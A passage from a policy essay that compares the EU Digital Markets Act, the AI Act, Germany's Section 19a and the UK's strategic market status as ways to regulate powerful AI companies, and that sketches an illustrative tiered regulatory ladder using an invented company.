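| Case, up to the fine | 12 months (a target) | 13 months |
| Total | About 22 months | Just under 24 months |

This leaves out the three-year record. A company that first passed 45 million users in January 2027 and stayed above that level would complete its record at the end of 2029. At Apple's pace, it would be fined for the first time around the end of 2031, five years after passing the threshold. If its case took as long as the two against Google, the fine would come in spring 2033.

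ChatGPT's duties as a search engine would begin around November 2028. By the same calculation, the first fine would come in about January 2030, seven years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI products change much faster than this. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched its full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Use of ChatGPT's search function in the EU grew fourteenfold in about the time Apple's case took to go from the first step to the fine. By the time the Commission had punished a practice, the company might have replaced both the product and the practice.

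The total makes the Act look slower than it is in one respect, because the duties apply about ten months after a company meets the thresholds, and a company that obeys them never needs to be fined. The requirement of a three-year record is the largest part of the delay and the easiest to remove. Legislators could drop it for AI companies, though the rules would then sometimes cover a company whose success turns out to be brief. Shortening the investigation would be harder, because the company has a right to see the evidence and answer it.

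### Three other ways to decide whom a law covers

The EU already uses a similar presumption for AI. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, under a provision worded much like the one in the Digital Markets Act.

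Under the AI Act, too, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on its capabilities, as Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* explains. One factor it may consider is the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users.

The AI Act can respond more quickly because it has no waiting period comparable to the Digital Markets Act's three-year record, and its duties apply above the threshold without a designation decision. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, according to the Center for Data Innovation, whereas changing the Digital Markets Act's figures takes new legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of flexibility important because AI changes so fast.

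The AI Act needs it, because training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. Models like it also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, which a count of training operations does not reflect. The count itself is open to dispute, because a developer might, for example, include or leave out failed training runs or the computing it used to generate training data. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* sensibly recommends treating such a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

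The AI Act's duties concern safety. Developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that supplied every government in Europe would owe the same duties as one with an equally capable model and few customers. The AI Act therefore takes account of a model's capability, which the Digital Markets Act does not, but neither law measures the developer's power.

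Germany and the United Kingdom rely more on investigations than on numerical thresholds to designate companies. Under Section 19a of Germany's competition law, in force since January 2021, the Federal Cartel Office can declare that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It weighs factors such as financial strength, access to data and control over other companies' routes to customers, without fixed thresholds. It can then choose which practices listed in the law to prohibit for that company. By the end of 2024 it had designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

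The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. OpenAI's 2024 revenue would very probably have been too low to qualify. The authority must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead. In October 2025 it designated Google for search and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

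| Law | What brings a company or model under it | Designated | Time needed | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Fixed figures, or an investigation | Seven companies | 45 working days after notification; about a year by investigation | One list for nearly all |
| AI Act | Training computation, or a Commission decision | None needed above the threshold | Notification within two weeks | One list, on safety |
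| Section 19a (Germany) | Investigation | Five companies by the end of 2024 | 7 to 21 months | Chosen for the company from a list |
| Strategic market status (UK) | Minimum turnover and an investigation | Apple and Google by October 2025 | About nine months | Written for the company |

On paper, the Digital Markets Act designates companies fastest, but only when measured from the end of the three-year record. The German authority could act against a fast-growing AI company in its first year of great success, and so could the British authority if the company met its turnover test. Both can also take account of where the market is heading.

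The British approach also adapts more easily to AI. The authority included Google's AI-written search summaries in its search designation but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep that choice under review. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their work out of the summaries while still appearing in ordinary search results. To impose the same rule, the EU would have to base it on a duty that legislators wrote before such summaries existed.

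But tailored duties take time after designation. Google had British strategic market status for more than three months before the authority proposed its first requirements. An authority with discretion can also choose not to open an investigation, as the British one did when it put off investigating cloud services. An AI company with friends in government would find it easier to lobby against an investigation than to dispute that it meets a numerical threshold.

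### What AI researchers have proposed

Few proposals from AI governance researchers refer to the Digital Markets Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan model theirs on banking and insurance, where large institutions face stricter rules than small ones because products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes a similar case and points out that regulating the firm would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. Both papers are mainly about safety, but their trigger would identify many of the companies that concern people worried about concentrated power.

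AI companies have also adopted their own graduated schemes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels at which they must strengthen security and restrict how they release a model. Unlike turnover figures in laws, these thresholds are based directly on what a model can do. However, each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. They are also meant to prevent misuse and accidents, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still become the only one with a very capable model.

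*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) deals more directly with power. It proposes independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence, a legal duty on those who deploy AI to act in the interests of the people affected, and publicly owned AI infrastructure. It also proposes time limits on AI systems' authority to make decisions, which could curb governments' dependence on AI suppliers better than anything in the Digital Markets Act. If a benefits agency had to renew an AI system's authority every few years, each renewal would be a chance to check whether the agency could still do without the supplier.

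*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) is one of the few papers to discuss the Act. It accepts the case for rules that apply in advance, but warns that a wide choice of AI applications does not make a market contestable if they all depend on the same cloud, chips or model. It suggests using public contracts to require documented interfaces, records the customer can take elsewhere, and workable exit plans. A government can do this for its own systems without designating any company as a gatekeeper.

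Competition specialists have drawn on the Act more. In its response to the 2026 review, the Open Markets Institute asked the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately as virtual assistants, and to investigate whether foundation models, the large models on which other products run, need their own category. It also asked for new duties not to restrict access to models, offer discriminatory terms to the companies that build on them, or tie AI to other services. These duties would protect a model's customers well but would not apply to a model with no outside customers.

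### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration that no legislature has proposed. It keeps the Act's automatic triggers, presumption and investigations, but drops the requirement of a three-year record and increases duties with power as well as with non-compliance. The first figure is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion, the 45 million users come from the Act, and the other numbers are invented.

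| Step | What brings a company to it | Who proves it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | €1 billion a year spent on AI research | The company notifies the regulator | Yearly reports on computing power, internal use of its best models, public contracts and partnerships |
| 2. Standard duties | Two of these: €10 billion a year spent on computing; 45 million monthly users in the EU; essential public systems in five member states | The regulator presumes power, and the company may rebut this | Independent audits; help for customers who switch; no contracts that stop them from using a rival |
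| 3. Tailored duties | Customers or governments could not realistically replace the company | The regulator, after up to 12 months' investigation | Measures written for that company |
| 4. Structural measures | Repeated breaches, or step 3 has failed and dependence is still growing | The regulator, before a court | A ban on acquisitions, or separation of businesses |

The regulator could open a step 3 investigation into any company already on step 1, without waiting for the figures in step 2.

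Suppose that Calder, an invented AI company, sells models to banks and governments and has few ordinary users.

| Year | AI research spending | Computing spending | Monthly EU users | Member states with essential systems on Calder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | €1.4 billion | €0.9 billion | 2 million | 0 |
| 2028 | €5 billion | €4 billion | 5 million | 2 |
| 2029 | €15 billion | €12 billion | 8 million | 6 |

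Calder reaches step 1 at the end of 2027 and files its first report by the end of February 2028. In 2029 it passes two of the three figures in step 2, and it notifies the regulator by the end of February 2030. The regulator has 45 working days to respond. Calder then has three months to prepare, so its standard duties begin in August.

The regulator already has Calder's reports, which show two countries' tax systems moving onto its models in 2028 and four more countries following. The regulator opens an investigation in March 2030 and finds a year later that three of the tax authorities could not change supplier without stopping tax collection for months. It orders Calder to document its systems, provide tools for moving the data, and take part in a yearly test that runs part of the work on a competitor's model. If Calder obeys and the authorities become able to switch suppliers, the case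 never reaches step 4.

Calder would probably have no obligations under the Digital Markets Act. It has 8 million users, below the threshold of 45 million, and selling models to governments may not be a service the Act lists at all. Even if the Commission treated those sales as cloud computing, a tax authority would hardly count as a business user.

The ladder would fail if Calder had no customers and used its models only to trade or to do research. Calder would then pass just one figure in step 2. The regulator would learn about the internal use from Calder's reports and could investigate, but nobody would depend on Calder, so it would not meet the test in step 3. Legislators could add a test for a large lead in capability, but they would then need a reliable way to compare unreleased models. The ladder also does not measure political influence, and it would do little about a company with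 no business in Europe.

### Whether to build on the Act

The best reason to build on the Act is that a law like it sets duties before anyone knows which companies will have to meet them, and while those companies may still be too weak to block it. ICLE opposes extending the Act to AI now, but concedes that waiting too long could let new gatekeeping positions become entrenched before policymakers respond.

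Automatic triggers may also withstand political pressure better than discretion, because a missed deadline is harder to hide than a decision not to open a case. The Commission made its first designations on schedule, while the reported delays that worry the Open Markets Institute concern enforcement decisions, whose timing officials can choose. This evidence is only suggestive, because those designations came before President Trump returned to office.

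ICLE objects that the Act assumes AI markets will develop like earlier platform markets. A social network becomes more useful as friends join, whereas one person gains little directly when others use the same AI model. ICLE argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would not have grown as they did if Google and Meta could easily have turned their data into a lead in AI. Fixed duties might then stop developers from experimenting before anyone knows what the market needs.

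This is a good argument against giving AI companies the Act's full list of duties today. It is much weaker against reporting duties, which don't require changes to the product. Competition among AI developers doesn't settle the question either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that several developers could depend on one cloud provider. A government could also depend on any one developer.

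A deeper problem is that the Act reduces power by opening access, which works for headphones and search results but may be dangerous for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes limiting who may obtain such capabilities, which would leave them in fewer hands. A regulator could ease, but not remove, this conflict by requiring access only for vetted users, much as the Commission let Google set security conditions for the most sensitive Android features. For the most dangerous models, audits and limits on internal use would be safer than a duty to share.

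The Act also covers only "undertakings", meaning entities engaged in economic activity. A government that used AI to monitor its opponents or replace uncooperative officials would concentrate power without becoming a gatekeeper. It might control the regulator, or rely on the company the regulator was investigating. Courts, parliaments and rules on public contracts would have to restrain such a government, because a scheme of graduated responses for companies gives nobody authority over the government that enforces it.
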